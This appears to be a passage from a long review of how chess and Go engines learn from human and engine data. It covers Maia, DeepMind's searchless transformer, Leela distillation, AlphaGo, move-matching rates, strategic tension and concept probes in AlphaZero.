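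Carlson tested how regular such trends are in Maia-3 by raising both players' ratings from 2400 to 3200 in three positions. In the opening and endgame positions, the predictions at 2600 and 3200 differed only slightly, with 5% to 10% of the probability shifting between moves. In the middlegame position, 39% of the probability shifted, and the top move's probability fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Carlson argues that the training data provides no basis for such a large change, since the model can't learn to distinguish 2700 from 3200 from the top rating band. Three positions are very few, and the test didn't measure whether the new predictions were better or worse moves.

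Researchers have tried similar requests outside chess. *Decision Transformer* (2021) introduced a model that learns from recorded attempts at a task, each labelled with the total reward it earned, and then chooses actions to match a requested reward. In some Atari games, such as Seaquest, the model could respond usefully to requests above the highest reward in its data. Extrapolation is therefore sometimes possible, but this result doesn't show that it is dependable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that training does not constrain what a model does when the requested reward is far above any in its data.

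Asking a model for a very high reward can also favour gambles. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) cites earlier findings that models given such targets may "count on luck". In the rook position, taking the pawn wins material if Black overlooks the checkmate, so a model trained only on White's wins might recommend the capture. Ratings are less prone to this problem because they reflect many games, so one lucky win hardly changes them.

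No published match seems to have tested a chess model at a requested rating far above its human data. The experiment would be easy to run, since anyone can set Maia-3 to 4000 and have it play a few hundred games against a fixed opponent. The same network would also need to play at 2600 and 3000 for comparison, with the temperature at zero throughout so that any gain from voting was the same at every setting. Even a clear improvement over the 2600 setting would not by itself show that the model had surpassed its sources, because a model can play below the rating it is asked for. Allie fell 240 points short of a rating that real players in its data had reached.

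## Which part of human data limits strength

Researchers can lower the temperature or request a higher rating to try to get stronger play from a model trained on unaltered human games. They can also change the data. A game record contains the positions, the move played in each, and the final result, and any of these could limit a network. The positions may not include those that strong play leads to, the moves include mistakes, and the result depends on later mistakes by both players.

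Several systems keep one part of the human data and replace the rest with an engine's output. Together, their results suggest that the positions from human games limit strength the least.

### Human positions with engine labels

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind took 10 million random Lichess games, kept the positions, and discarded the moves and results. The games contained about 530 million distinct positions. For every legal move in each position, Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds estimating the mover's chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion labels, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

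A transformer with 270 million parameters then learned to predict these estimates. To play, the program uses the network to estimate the winning chance of each legal move and picks the move with the highest. It doesn't examine later positions, so the network has to approximate the results of Stockfish's search with a single evaluation of each move.

In the rook position from earlier, a human record might show White taking the pawn and going on to win because Black overlooked the checkmate. But Stockfish's label for the same capture is a winning chance of 0%.

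In blitz games against people on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895, far above most of the players whose games supplied its training positions. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, which memorization can't explain because only 1.3% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. Positions from ordinary human games therefore don't limit a network to ordinary human strength.

How often each position appears in the training data does matter. Ruoss and colleagues normally used every distinct position equally often. When they instead trained a small network on positions at their frequency in real games, where common openings recur many times, its puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9%.

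When an engine labels the training data, the strength of that engine, called the teacher, becomes the likely limit. In a tournament between engines, the network was rated 2299 and its teacher, Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per legal move, was rated 2711. With that gap, the network would score about 9% against its teacher. Ruoss and colleagues write that such training is "unlikely to significantly outperform the oracle", meaning the teacher.

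The network's size explains part of the shortfall. Versions with 9 million and 136 million parameters were rated 2025 and 2259, but the last doubling in size added only 40 points. More accurate labels did not help a small network. When Stockfish was given ten times as long per move, the network's puzzle accuracy barely changed, from 84.0% to 83.3%.

### Why the rating depends on the opponents

The same network's Lichess rating was 2299 when it played mostly against bots, 596 points lower than against people. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three explanations but did not measure how much each contributes.

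Unlike people, bots usually don't resign lost games, so the network has to finish them. This is hard for it because Stockfish's labels give every forced checkmate the same 100%. In a winning position, several moves can look equally good, and the network can switch between plans without making progress. It also receives no record of earlier positions, so it can stumble into a draw by repetition. To reduce the switching, the team let Stockfish choose the move when the network's top five all had a winning chance above 99% and Stockfish agreed, so the program got some help from search in games it was already winning.

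People and bots also rarely play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. Finally, a chess master who examined the games found occasional tactical mistakes, which engines may punish more reliably than people do.

### The dispute over "grandmaster level"

The first version of the study was titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024). A LessWrong post, *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, questioned the "grandmaster-level" description but was later updated to accept it, based on unpublished results from the DeepMind team. The study's October 2024 version has a new title and limits the claim to games against people.

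The claim is reasonable for blitz on Lichess. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) gives 2730 as the median Lichess blitz rating of grandmasters, and the network's rating of 2895, from 174 games, is well above that.

The claim has little support at slower speeds. People play better with more time, while a network without search gains nothing from it. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for all such networks because no one has tested them at the time limits of serious tournaments. They add that online ratings are much higher than ratings for games played in person. In *The Google Searchless chess engine*, grandmaster Matthew Sadler reports scoring 78% in 101 games against a Leela network that played without search. He estimates the network's strength at 2450 to 2550 but calls the estimate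 "rather unreliable".

### One move or a score for every move

A game record shows only one move per position, which could limit a network even if every move were excellent. Ruoss and colleagues tested this with Stockfish's choices instead of human ones. They trained three networks with 9 million parameters on positions from the same million games. One learned Stockfish's estimate for every legal move, another learned its estimate for each position as a whole, and the last learned only which move Stockfish considered best. The networks then played each other:

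| What the network learned | Rating, same games | Rating, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for every legal move | +492 | +252 |
| Estimate for the position | +257 | +264 |
| Best move only | 0 | 0 |

The first network's extra lead in the middle column comes from having about 30 times as many examples. With equal numbers of examples, the networks that learned either kind of estimate scored about 250 points higher than the one that learned the best move. Some of that gap may come from extra computation during play, since the networks that learned estimates run once for every legal move, while the other runs once per position.

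A single chosen move doesn't show whether the alternatives were nearly as good or lost at once. An imitation model would have this disadvantage even if it learned from perfect players. To measure how much human mistakes weaken the model further, researchers could train the same network twice on the same positions, once with the human moves and once with Stockfish's, but Ruoss and colleagues did not train on the human moves.

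### What human results teach

A network can predict results well and still choose bad moves. Suppose the players in the rook position are beginners, and only one in 20 notices the checkmate after White takes the pawn. If the other games are even, White's average result after the capture is −0.05. After the sound move h2–h3, White is still a pawn down and might average −0.1. A network trained on these results would rate the capture above h2–h3, even though the capture allows checkmate. Its estimates would be accurate for games between beginners but wrong against a strong opponent.

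A search would correct this error, because the checkmate is only one half-move away. If the refutation took 15 moves, the search would probably stop before reaching it and rely on the misleading estimate.

Human results are also scarce. A 40-move game contains 80 chosen moves but only one result, so a large network can memorise how individual games ended. Silver and colleagues gave human results so little weight because of this problem.

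The first version of AlphaGo learned to evaluate positions from the results of self-play games, not human games. No published experiment seems to have replaced only the results while keeping the human positions and moves, so it is unknown how much learning from human results limits an engine's strength.

### Human moves as a starting point

AlphaGo Fan, the version that defeated the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, had separate policy and value networks. According to Silver and colleagues, the policy network first learned to predict experts' moves and then improved by playing against itself. The value network learned to predict who would win those games.

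AlphaGo Lee, which beat the world-class professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, had larger networks. Its value network learned from games the whole program, including its search, played against itself. DeepMind repeated this several times, so the program was already learning partly from its own improved play.

AlphaGo Master used almost the same training method as AlphaGo Zero but started by learning from human moves. In January 2017 it won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. On its own Go scale, DeepMind rated AlphaGo Fan at 3,144, AlphaGo Lee at 3,739, AlphaGo Master at 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero at 5,185.

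Starting its training on human moves did not prevent AlphaGo Master from becoming far stronger than human players. It may have made Master somewhat weaker, but the program's 327-point Elo deficit to AlphaGo Zero could also come from its hand-designed features or a smaller network.

Network design had a large effect on strength. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same stored self-play games. Replacing the older design with one from image recognition added more than 600 points, and combining policy and value in a single network added about another 600. These gains are large enough to account for the whole difference in strength between Lee and Master, so that difference is weak evidence about the effect of their data.

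### What search adds

Search adds information about moves that nobody played. A program that searches each of the 80 positions in a 40-move game with 800 visits makes up to 64,000 evaluations, mostly of positions that never arose in the game.

Search can correct the network's evaluation of a position even though the network itself supplies most of these evaluations. The network can evaluate a position wrongly but evaluate the positions that follow from it correctly. Search uses the rules to reach those later positions, then uses their evaluations to correct the first one, as it did for White's capture in the rook example.

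Unlike a majority vote, training on search results can go beyond the moves humans play. AlphaGo Master initially used human games to guess which moves to search, and its later training targets came from search.

### Learning from stored engine games

Self-play takes a lot of computation, mainly because every move needs hundreds of network evaluations. But other networks can learn from the games once they have been played. Haque and colleagues report that the Leela project's distilled tournament networks were stronger than the networks that generated the games they were trained on.

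Monroe and colleagues trained their 2026 network on games from an April 2024 Leela run, keeping only those played after the program's strength had levelled off. A network with 100 million parameters had played these games, using 600 search visits per move. The new network has 191 million parameters and the same Chessformer design as Maia-3. It learned to predict the share of search visits each move received and the result of each game.

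The new network was rated 2374 when it played the top move of its policy and 2466 when it evaluated the position after every legal move and chose the move that led to the best one. The same tournament included DeepMind's 270-million-parameter transformer, whose rating Monroe and colleagues set to the published 2299 to anchor the rating scale. When the new network plays from its policy, it needs less than a fiftieth of the transformer's computation per move.

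This comparison doesn't show that engine positions are better training data than human ones, because the designs also differ. An older Leela network, similar in size to the new one but with an image-recognition design, had also learned from self-play. It was rated only 2096 by policy and 2168 by value, weaker than the transformer that had learned from human positions. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) had already reported that the project's latest networks solved more hard puzzles than DeepMind's, also without search.

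The teacher's strength appears to matter much more than the design of its network. In early experiments, Monroe and colleagues trained Chessformer networks on games played by image-recognition networks and on games played by other Chessformers, and the students reached almost the same strength. They give no figures for this comparison.

They also report that the new network was stronger than the one that generated its data. This is compatible with a ceiling, because the training targets came from the older network combined with search, which is much stronger than either network alone. Ruoss and colleagues found that another Leela network was rated 2292 using its policy alone and 2858 with 400 visits of search.

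### Trying to go further without search

A distilled network learns to copy a search but has to play without one. Miłosz and colleagues argue that this causes two problems. Visit shares are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that can't search. The training games also come from a stronger player, so they may not cover the positions the network reaches when it plays alone.

In August 2026 they tried to solve both problems by having the network rated 2374 play against itself without search. After each move, they calculated

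A = (1 − v′) − v

where v is the network's expected score before the move, from 0 to 1, and v′ is the opponent's expected score afterwards. If v is 0.55 and v′ is 0.35, the player's expected score has risen to 0.65 and A is 0.10. Training makes the move more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative.

On its own, this rule made the network repeat itself. One sequence of four half-moves from the starting position ended up with 99.9% of the probability. Miłosz and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the loss,

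β × Σ b × log(b / p)

where b is the original network's probability for a move, p is the new network's, and the sum runs over all legal moves. The penalty becomes large if the new network almost stops playing a move that the original considered promising. In some runs they also lowered the temperature as the likely result of the game became clearer.

After 2,000 training steps, they tested each version on 100,000 puzzles and in games:

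| Further training | Puzzles solved | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 0 |
| Self-play with penalty, varying temperature | 94.9% | +11.7 ± 8.3 |
| Self-play with penalty, fixed temperature | 94.7% | +16.6 ± 8.3 |
| Self-play with a bonus for spreading probability over all moves, varying temperature | 94.9% | −5.8 ± 8.3 |
| Puzzle solutions only | 96.8% | −258.0 ± 9.1 |

The largest gain equals a score of about 52% against the original network, and it is probably a little inflated because the researchers tried many settings. The puzzle-only network became much better at puzzles but scored only 22% against the original in 1,000 games. Puzzles always contain a decisive move, so training on them alone prepares a network badly for ordinary positions. The choice of training positions can therefore make a network much weaker even when every label is correct.

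Self-play mostly promoted moves that the original network had nearly chosen. When the original network gave the solution more than a 30% probability but still preferred a wrong move, self-play fixed about 41% of the errors. When it gave the solution less than 5%, self-play fixed none of the 390 errors. Without search, the network can learn only from moves it actually tries, and it rarely tries moves it considers improbable. The training run was short, so a longer one might achieve more.

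### A language model with an engine network inside

Queen, which Bhaskar and colleagues presented in October 2026, plays chess and explains its moves in words. It combines a Leela network of 240 million parameters with a small general-purpose language model. Layers added between the two let the language model use the Leela network's internal representation of the board.

Bhaskar and colleagues first trained the connecting layers on questions about positions, such as which pieces attack a given square. They then trained Queen on about 8,400 explanations written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, after removing those that recommended illegal moves or clear mistakes. This early version was rated 1782.

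Queen then went through seven rounds of a process resembling AlphaZero's training. In each round, Queen analysed the positions that each of three candidate moves led to, and another language model combined the analyses into an explanation of the original position. Stockfish helped choose the positions and candidate moves, and checked whether the new explanation recommended better play than Queen's old one. Queen was trained on the explanations that passed. Most of the starting positions came from human games and puzzles.

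Queen's first explanations came from GPT-5.6-Sol, which was rated 2071. The final version of Queen was rated 2697 in the same test, so the strength of that source did not cap its own. These ratings are rough because each comes from only 32 games against engines. Queen's rating fell by 105 points in one round before rising again.

To measure the Leela network's contribution, Bhaskar and colleagues replaced it with a written list of the pieces and their squares. They did this only for the early version, so the fair comparison is 1782 with the Leela network and 514 without it. The version without it lost all 32 games, and 514 is the rating that the calculation assigns to that result. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) instead subtracts 514 from the final 2697, which compares versions from different stages of training.

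The Leela network was not enough either. When the researchers kept it but skipped the questions about positions, Queen again lost every game. The language model had to learn how to use the network's information. The final version was still weaker than the Leela network inside it, whose rating Novaknown reports as 2987 on the same scale.

### Which ratings are comparable

The table below gives the data, search and strength of these systems. Only ratings with the same entry in the last column are comparable. "Engine pool" refers to tournaments between engines, on the scale where DeepMind's transformer is rated 2299. Two teams ran such tournaments, and their ratings for the transformer's smaller versions differed by no more than 20 points, so their results can reasonably share a scale. Queen's test used a scale tied to Lichess ratings, on which a newer relative of the 2374-rated Leela network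 is rated 2987. The newer network is probably stronger, but much of that difference must come from the scale.

| System | Training positions | Labels | Search during play | Rating | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's transformer | Human games | Stockfish's estimate for every move | None | 2299 | Engine pool |
| Its teacher, Stockfish 16 | – | – | 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | Engine pool |
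| Distilled Leela network, by policy | Leela's self-play | Visit shares and results | None | 2374 | Engine pool |
| Distilled Leela network, by value | Leela's self-play | Visit shares and results | One half-move | 2466 | Engine pool |
| The same network after self-play without search, by policy | Its own games | Changes in its expected score | None | about 2386 | Engine pool |
| DeepMind's transformer | Human games | Stockfish's estimate for every move | None, except to finish won games | 2895 | Lichess blitz against people |
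| Queen, final version | Human games, puzzles and its own games | Explanations checked by Stockfish | None | 2697 | Queen's test |
| Queen, early version | Human games and puzzles | Explanations by GPT-5.6-Sol | None | 1782 | Queen's test |
| Queen, early version without the Leela network | Human games and puzzles | Explanations by GPT-5.6-Sol | None | 514 (lost every game) | Queen's test |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then its own | Human moves, then search and results | Yes | 4,858 | DeepMind's Go scale |
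| AlphaGo Zero | Its own games | Search and results | Yes | 5,185 | DeepMind's Go scale |

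## How engine moves differ from human moves

Engine play can differ from human play in which moves are chosen, how good they are, and how games develop from beginning to end. These differences need separate measurements because two players can choose different moves that are equally good, and players of equal strength can steer their games towards very different positions.

### Choosing a different move

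When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg developed Maia, they also tested how often ordinary engines choose the move a person played. They used about 500,000 Lichess positions for each of nine rating bands from 1100 to 1900. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, put the match rates at around 43% for Leela and 38% for Stockfish. Maia-3 matches 57.1% on a similar test, according to Monroe and colleagues. Individual versions of the engines varied a good deal:

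| Engine version | Best match rate | Rating of the players it matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Leela 1000 | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela 1600 | 31.4% | 1100 |
| Leela 2200 | 37.1% | 1100 |
| Leela 2700 | 40.2% | 1400 |
| Leela 3200 | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 9 | 39.8% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |

The numbers after Leela's name are ratings on the project's internal scale, which can't be converted directly to Lichess ratings. Leela's earliest versions played almost at random and matched few human moves, but they matched more as training made the program stronger. Stockfish's match rate depends much less on its strength. Searching 15 half-moves ahead instead of one makes Stockfish a far better player but adds only two percentage points to its match rate.

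Stockfish also matched strong players more often than weak ones at every depth. At depth 15, it matched players rated 1900 about five percentage points more often than players rated 1100. The strongest versions nearly always predicted moves best, even for weak players. A plausible reason is that weak players often find the best move, and when they don't, their mistakes differ from those of a shallow search.

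Tang and colleagues extended the comparison to stronger players. Stockfish at depth 15 matched 36.9% of moves by players rated up to 1600 and 44.6% of moves by players rated above 2000. Leela 3200 matched 40.0% and 47.8%. The two studies' results differ for weaker versions of Leela. In Tang and colleagues' tests, Leela 1500 matched 48.7% of the strongest group's moves, slightly more than Leela 3200, while Leela 1600 matched at most 31.4% in the earlier tests. The labels may refer to different networks, so it is unclear how much Leela's strength affects its match rate.

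McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Leela and Maia both matched human moves more often in positions where one move was much better than the rest. Such moves are often obvious, like recapturing a piece.

### Does disagreement mean error?

It is tempting to treat the share of unmatched moves as a measure of human error. In a blog post, Gavin makes this argument about Go, based on DeepMind's finding that AlphaGo Zero's network predicts only about half of professionals' moves. The argument runs roughly as follows:

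1. AlphaGo Zero plays far better than any person.
2. It would choose a different move from a top professional half the time.
3. So top professionals play inferior moves at least half the time.
4. Go is an excellent environment for learning, with few rules and fast, objective feedback.
5. So experts in more complex fields should also make inferior decisions at least half the time.

Steps 1 and 2 describe different players. AlphaGo Zero was far stronger than any professional when it used search, but DeepMind compared professionals' moves with the network's most probable move, chosen without search. The network alone was rated slightly below AlphaGo Fan, the weakest of the AlphaGo versions described earlier. The comparison therefore doesn't show how often the full program would disagree with a professional.

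An engine could disagree with human players half the time without either being wrong, because several moves can be equally good. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained AlphaZero on chess four times, changing only the random starting point of the training, and compared Black's replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening in which White's bishop comes out to b5 on the third move. Two of the networks gave 86% and 89% of the probability to attacking the bishop with a pawn. The other two gave 89% and 93% to bringing out a knight. Opening theory records no major difference between the two replies, so the disagreement doesn't mean that any of the networks was badly wrong.

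Engines of different designs often disagree. In McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's tests, Leela 3200 and Stockfish at depth 15 chose the same move in only 47% of positions, about as often as Leela matched people rated 1900. If every position had a single best move, at least one engine would be wrong in the other 53%. The engines were not perfect, so some of these disagreements must involve real errors, but the match rate cannot show how many. *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, which describes a statistical model of human play, therefore counts matches with the engine's first choice separately from matches with any move of equal value.

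The engine can also be wrong, as Leela's mistakes in simple endgames showed. Suppose a professional and an engine choose different moves in 50 of 100 positions, and that the moves are equally good in 30 of these, the engine's is better in 15 and the professional's is better in 5. The professional has then made 15 mistakes, plus any that the engine also made.

Gavin concedes in a comment below the post that moves within a plan are not independent either. An engine might recommend advancing a pawn immediately, while a player prefers to spend five moves preparing the advance. If the engine still recommends the advance in each of those five positions, a single difference produces five mismatches. The preparation might be harmless, or it might all be one mistake.

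The extension to other fields has a further problem, because how often people choose an inferior option depends on how many options they have as well as on their expertise. A Go player often has more than 200 legal moves, whereas a doctor choosing between two treatments would be right half the time by tossing a coin. Professional Go players clearly play inferior moves, or they would not lose to the program, but the match rate doesn't measure how many of these moves they play or how serious they are.

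### The cost of a different move

Win-probability loss directly measures how much a move lowers a player's chance of winning. Suppose White has five plausible moves with the invented evaluations below. The winning chances come from the Lichess curve given earlier.

| White's move | Evaluation in centipawns | Winning chance | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralise a rook | +40 | 53.7% | 0 |
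| Bring out a knight | +38 | 53.5% | 0.2 |
| Advance a side pawn | +35 | 53.2% | 0.5 |
| Exchange queens | 0 | 50.0% | 3.7 |
| Take a poisoned pawn | −400 | 18.7% | 35.0 |

In one group of players, 50% choose the rook move, which is the engine's choice, 30% the knight move and 20% the pawn advance. This group loses less than 0.2 points on average. In another group, 90% choose the rook move and 10% take the poisoned pawn. The second group matches the engine far more often but loses an average of 3.5 points, about 20 times as much.

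Human annotators routinely disagree with the engine about moves that lose only 10 to 20 points, often for sound practical reasons. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), which tests chess commentary written by language models, left out 60 of its 325 positions because the move played fell in that range.

Elite players lose very little expected score per move. *Discussion about the level of play at the World Championship match* (Cmiel, 2025) reports an analysis by the economist Mehmet Ismail, who counts "missed points", the expected score a player gives up compared with the engine's best moves. A player who turns a drawn position into a lost one misses half a point. In the first 12 games of the 2024 title match, Ding Liren and Gukesh Dommaraju missed an average of 0.4 points per game, or one hundredth of a point per move in a 40-move game. Until 1921, players in title matches missed more than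 one point per game.

Ismail's measure also distinguishes between games with the same accuracy percentage. The players scored about 96% in both the second and seventh games of the match. They missed only 0.07 points in the second but a full point in the seventh, which is equivalent to losing from a winning position. The seventh game was long, and its many accurate moves kept the percentage high despite the mistakes.

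Strong players can lose without any single large mistake. Plysight's *Gukesh Dommaraju's chess, by the numbers* (2026) covers 79 slow games that Gukesh, the world champion, played between August 2025 and September 2026. He lost 21 of them, and 20 of those losses contained no blunder by the analysis site's definition. Chances for a sizable advantage can also be rare at this level. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 10* (2026) counted one missed chance in the tenth game of the 2026 title match, which Gukesh drew on 6 December.

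The gap between elite players and engines narrowed over several decades. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) compared more than 11.6 million moves from 1985 to 2021 with the choices of Stockfish 16. The moves came from slow games by leading players, juniors and seniors, excluding the first ten moves and everything after move 60. Over time, the top 20 players matched Stockfish more often and lost less winning chance per move, although their play got slightly worse in 2020 and 2021.

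### When an evaluation means something different to people

An engine's evaluation assumes that both sides will play well afterwards, which people may not manage. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, measured how many viable alternatives there are along the engine's best line, so a line of forced moves scores low. Most non-experts struggled with high-scoring lines, especially when neither side was ahead by more than 100 centipawns, as in about two thirds of positions. Win-probability loss can therefore penalise players for avoiding lines they could not have handled.

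*Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) reports that some positions that engines evaluate as equal reliably produce unequal results in human games. Regan, Biswas and Zhou, in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, found that people score 2–3% less from a given evaluation when it is their turn to move. This may be because the evaluation is based on the best move, which the player might not find.

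Regan and colleagues also found that the average error per move increases with either side's advantage, much more sharply for people than for computers. Indifference may explain part of this, since a player who is winning easily has little reason to look for the best move.

### Tension over a whole game

Differences between single moves don't show whether engines steer the game as a whole differently. Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025), in *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, studied this by turning each position into a network. Its nodes are the pieces and the contested empty squares, and it has three kinds of link:

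- An attack link joins a piece to an enemy piece that it can capture.
- A defence link joins a piece to a friendly piece if it could recapture after an enemy took that piece.
- A control link joins a piece to an empty square if it could capture an enemy piece that moved there.

The researchers write the links as a table of numbers, A, with a row and a column for every node. Strategic tension is the table's largest eigenvalue, the largest number λ for which

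A × x = λ × x

has a solution x other than zero. Less formally, λ is the factor by which the number of routes through the network grows with each extra step.

For example, suppose a white knight on d4 attacks a black pawn on e6, which a black rook on e8 defends. If only attacks and defences count as links, the knight and the rook are each linked to the pawn, and λ is √2, or about 1.41. If the knight were on c7 instead, it would attack the rook as well. Each piece would then be linked to the other two, and λ would be 2. Tension is therefore high when many pieces attack and defend one another, and a single capture can then affect much of the board.

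Cerioli and colleagues compared 1,200 grandmaster games with 1,200 games between Stockfish and Leela from the Top Chess Engine Championship. In both sets, tension rose until about the 30th half-move, stayed high until about the 60th and then fell. Tension peaked higher in the human games but fell more slowly in the engine games. (An appendix contradicts the main text by describing the human mid-game peak as lower.) People also exchanged pieces more often, with captures making up 20.2% of moves in the human games and 13.0% in the engine games.

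Time limits could explain some of these differences. The main human sample consists of fast games, while the engines typically had two hours each plus 12 seconds a move. Grandmasters sustained more tension in slow games than in fast ones, so their slow games are the fairer comparison. According to the appendix, the slow human games still had less tension in their middle stages than the engine games did.

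Openings are harder to rule out as an explanation. The human peak comes around the point where players leave memorised openings, and Cerioli and colleagues attribute it mainly to preparation. The engines often could not choose their openings, since the tournament's rules did not let Leela select them from a database until 2023. Stockfish's evaluations show one side ahead almost from the start of the engine games, while the human games stayed level through the opening. The engines may therefore have been playing positions that people would have avoided.

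Game length also affects the results, because the engine games lasted longer. Cerioli and colleagues add up each group's tension over the first 150 half-moves. If a game that ends early adds nothing after its last move, the total partly measures length. If the average at each point includes only unfinished games, the later human figures come from an unusual minority of long games. The researchers say that tension falls more slowly in drawn engine games mainly because those games are longer.

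For two further tests, the researchers generated games by having Stockfish play from positions in the openings of human games. Total tension rose with search depth, but depth accounted for only about half of the variation, whereas ratings accounted for about 97% in human games. At depths 1 to 5, Stockfish still sustained more tension than people of similar estimated strength. This is the best evidence that strength alone doesn't explain the difference, but the researchers describe their strength estimates as coarse.

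High tension alone is not a sign of skill, since games of random moves had more tension than either human or engine games. Random players leave threats unresolved by accident. The study supports the claim that the engine games stayed complicated for longer, but it doesn't separate the engines' own tendencies from the effects of openings, time limits and game length.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

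Engines can produce different moves and patterns from humans while using the same concepts. McGrath and colleagues tested whether AlphaZero's network, which had learned without human games, represented ideas that people use. They trained simple probes, like those described earlier for Maia-2, to predict human-defined concepts from the network's internal numbers. The concepts included the components of Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation and 116 others, such as forks and pins. The test positions came from 100,000 human games.

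The researchers ran the probes at each of the network's 20 layers and at many stages of training. They scored most numerical concepts by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. After 64,000 training steps, r² for Stockfish's overall evaluation rose above 0.75 by the tenth layer. Probes could also detect whether the opponent threatened checkmate, so the network looked ahead to some extent even without search. Many concepts were easier to predict from the internal numbers than from the raw board, which suggests that the network had computed them.

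The probes failed for some concepts, particularly ones about pawns. Some of their errors reflected a difference in how the engines search. In the 12 positions where the probe most overestimated Stockfish's score for White, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to account for the capture because its search plays the exchange out. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to account for it.

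A successful probe does not prove that the network uses a concept, since it may detect something that merely goes along with it. McGrath and colleagues therefore also tried to predict the network's value from differences in the number of each kind of piece:

v ≈ tanh(w₁d₁ + … + w₅d₅ + b)

Here d₁ to d₅ are the differences in pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, w₁ to w₅ are their fitted weights, b is a constant, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. After about 128,000 training steps, the weights were close to the values beginners learn, with a rook worth about five pawns and a queen nine. In a similar analysis of broader concepts, material became important first, followed by king safety, threats and mobility.

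Before seeing the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, examined games between successive versions of AlphaZero and described a similar order of learning. He found that the version from 32,000 training steps evaluated material better than the one from 16,000, and that the main improvement by 64,000 was in king safety.

Later studies have extended this work. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) measures how the moves each layer favours would change concepts such as material, which connects the concepts more directly to choices. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) applies probes to DeepMind's transformer, which learned from Stockfish's labels instead of self-play. Monroe and colleagues found features for forks and pins in Chessformer networks, along with less familiar patterns. *Bridging the Human-AI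 Knowledge Gap* (2023) found that AlphaZero's knowledge also goes beyond human concepts, since its games contain features that are absent from human games.

### AlphaZero's openings and human history

AlphaZero rediscovered many human openings. Silver and colleagues found that during training it frequently played each of the 12 openings that people play most often online. McGrath and colleagues found that much of this rediscovery was sudden. AlphaZero initially assigned a combined probability of 20% to Black's four most familiar replies to e2–e4, and this had risen to 80% soon after 25,000 training steps.

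The route differed from human history, however. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of White's first moves by their entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each move. An even choice among n moves has an entropy of log₂ n bits.

| First moves | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top human games, end of the 20th century | 1.87 | 3.7 |
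| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after training, three runs | 2.76–3.02 | 6.8–8.1 |

People at first overwhelmingly preferred e2–e4 and gradually adopted alternatives, while AlphaZero started by choosing equally among all 20 legal first moves and then narrowed them down. The trends run in opposite directions partly because AlphaZero started with the most variety possible, which could only decrease. The early human figure comes from only 135 recorded games. AlphaZero's remaining variety partly reflects the randomness that its training adds to move selection, so it doesn't show that the program rated seven or eight first moves as equally good.

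In the Ruy Lopez, two of the four AlphaZero runs came to prefer the knight reply, called the Berlin Defence, soon after learning the basics of the game. People long considered it slightly worse than the traditional pawn move, until Kramnik championed it at the top level and it became fashionable. The other two runs settled on the pawn move, so self-play did not consistently favour the defence that people had underrated.

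## What people value in play and what engines are trained for

The move that people would make, the move they would like to see and the move that would help them can all be different. Suppose a club player has three options, with these invented numbers:

| Move | Share of similar players who choose it | Expected score with perfect play | Expected score if this player continues alone |
|---|---|---|---|
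| Exchange queens | 55% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Quiet rook move | 40% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bishop sacrifice | 5% | 1.00 | 0.34 |

The sacrifice wins by force, but the player must then find three difficult moves in a row and has a 70% chance of finding each. An imitation model predicts the queen exchange, an engine plays the sacrifice, and a helpful adviser recommends the rook move. Spectators would probably enjoy the sacrifice most, and might enjoy it just as much if it were unsound.

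A self-play engine learns only from the results of its games, so its training doesn't reward it for predicting, pleasing or helping people, although its moves may sometimes do all three.

### Predicting which moves people call brilliant

Annotators mark a move they admire with two exclamation marks. Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, collected 820 such moves from popular annotated games on Lichess, along with about 3,200 other annotated moves that nobody had marked as bad. They analysed each move with both Leela and a Maia network, using searches of 10 to 100,000 positions.

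A small network trained on these searches distinguished brilliant moves from the others with 79% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A simpler statistical model reached 74% with the same information, but 61% when given only the winning chances from the longest searches. The strength of a move therefore only partly explains why people call it brilliant.

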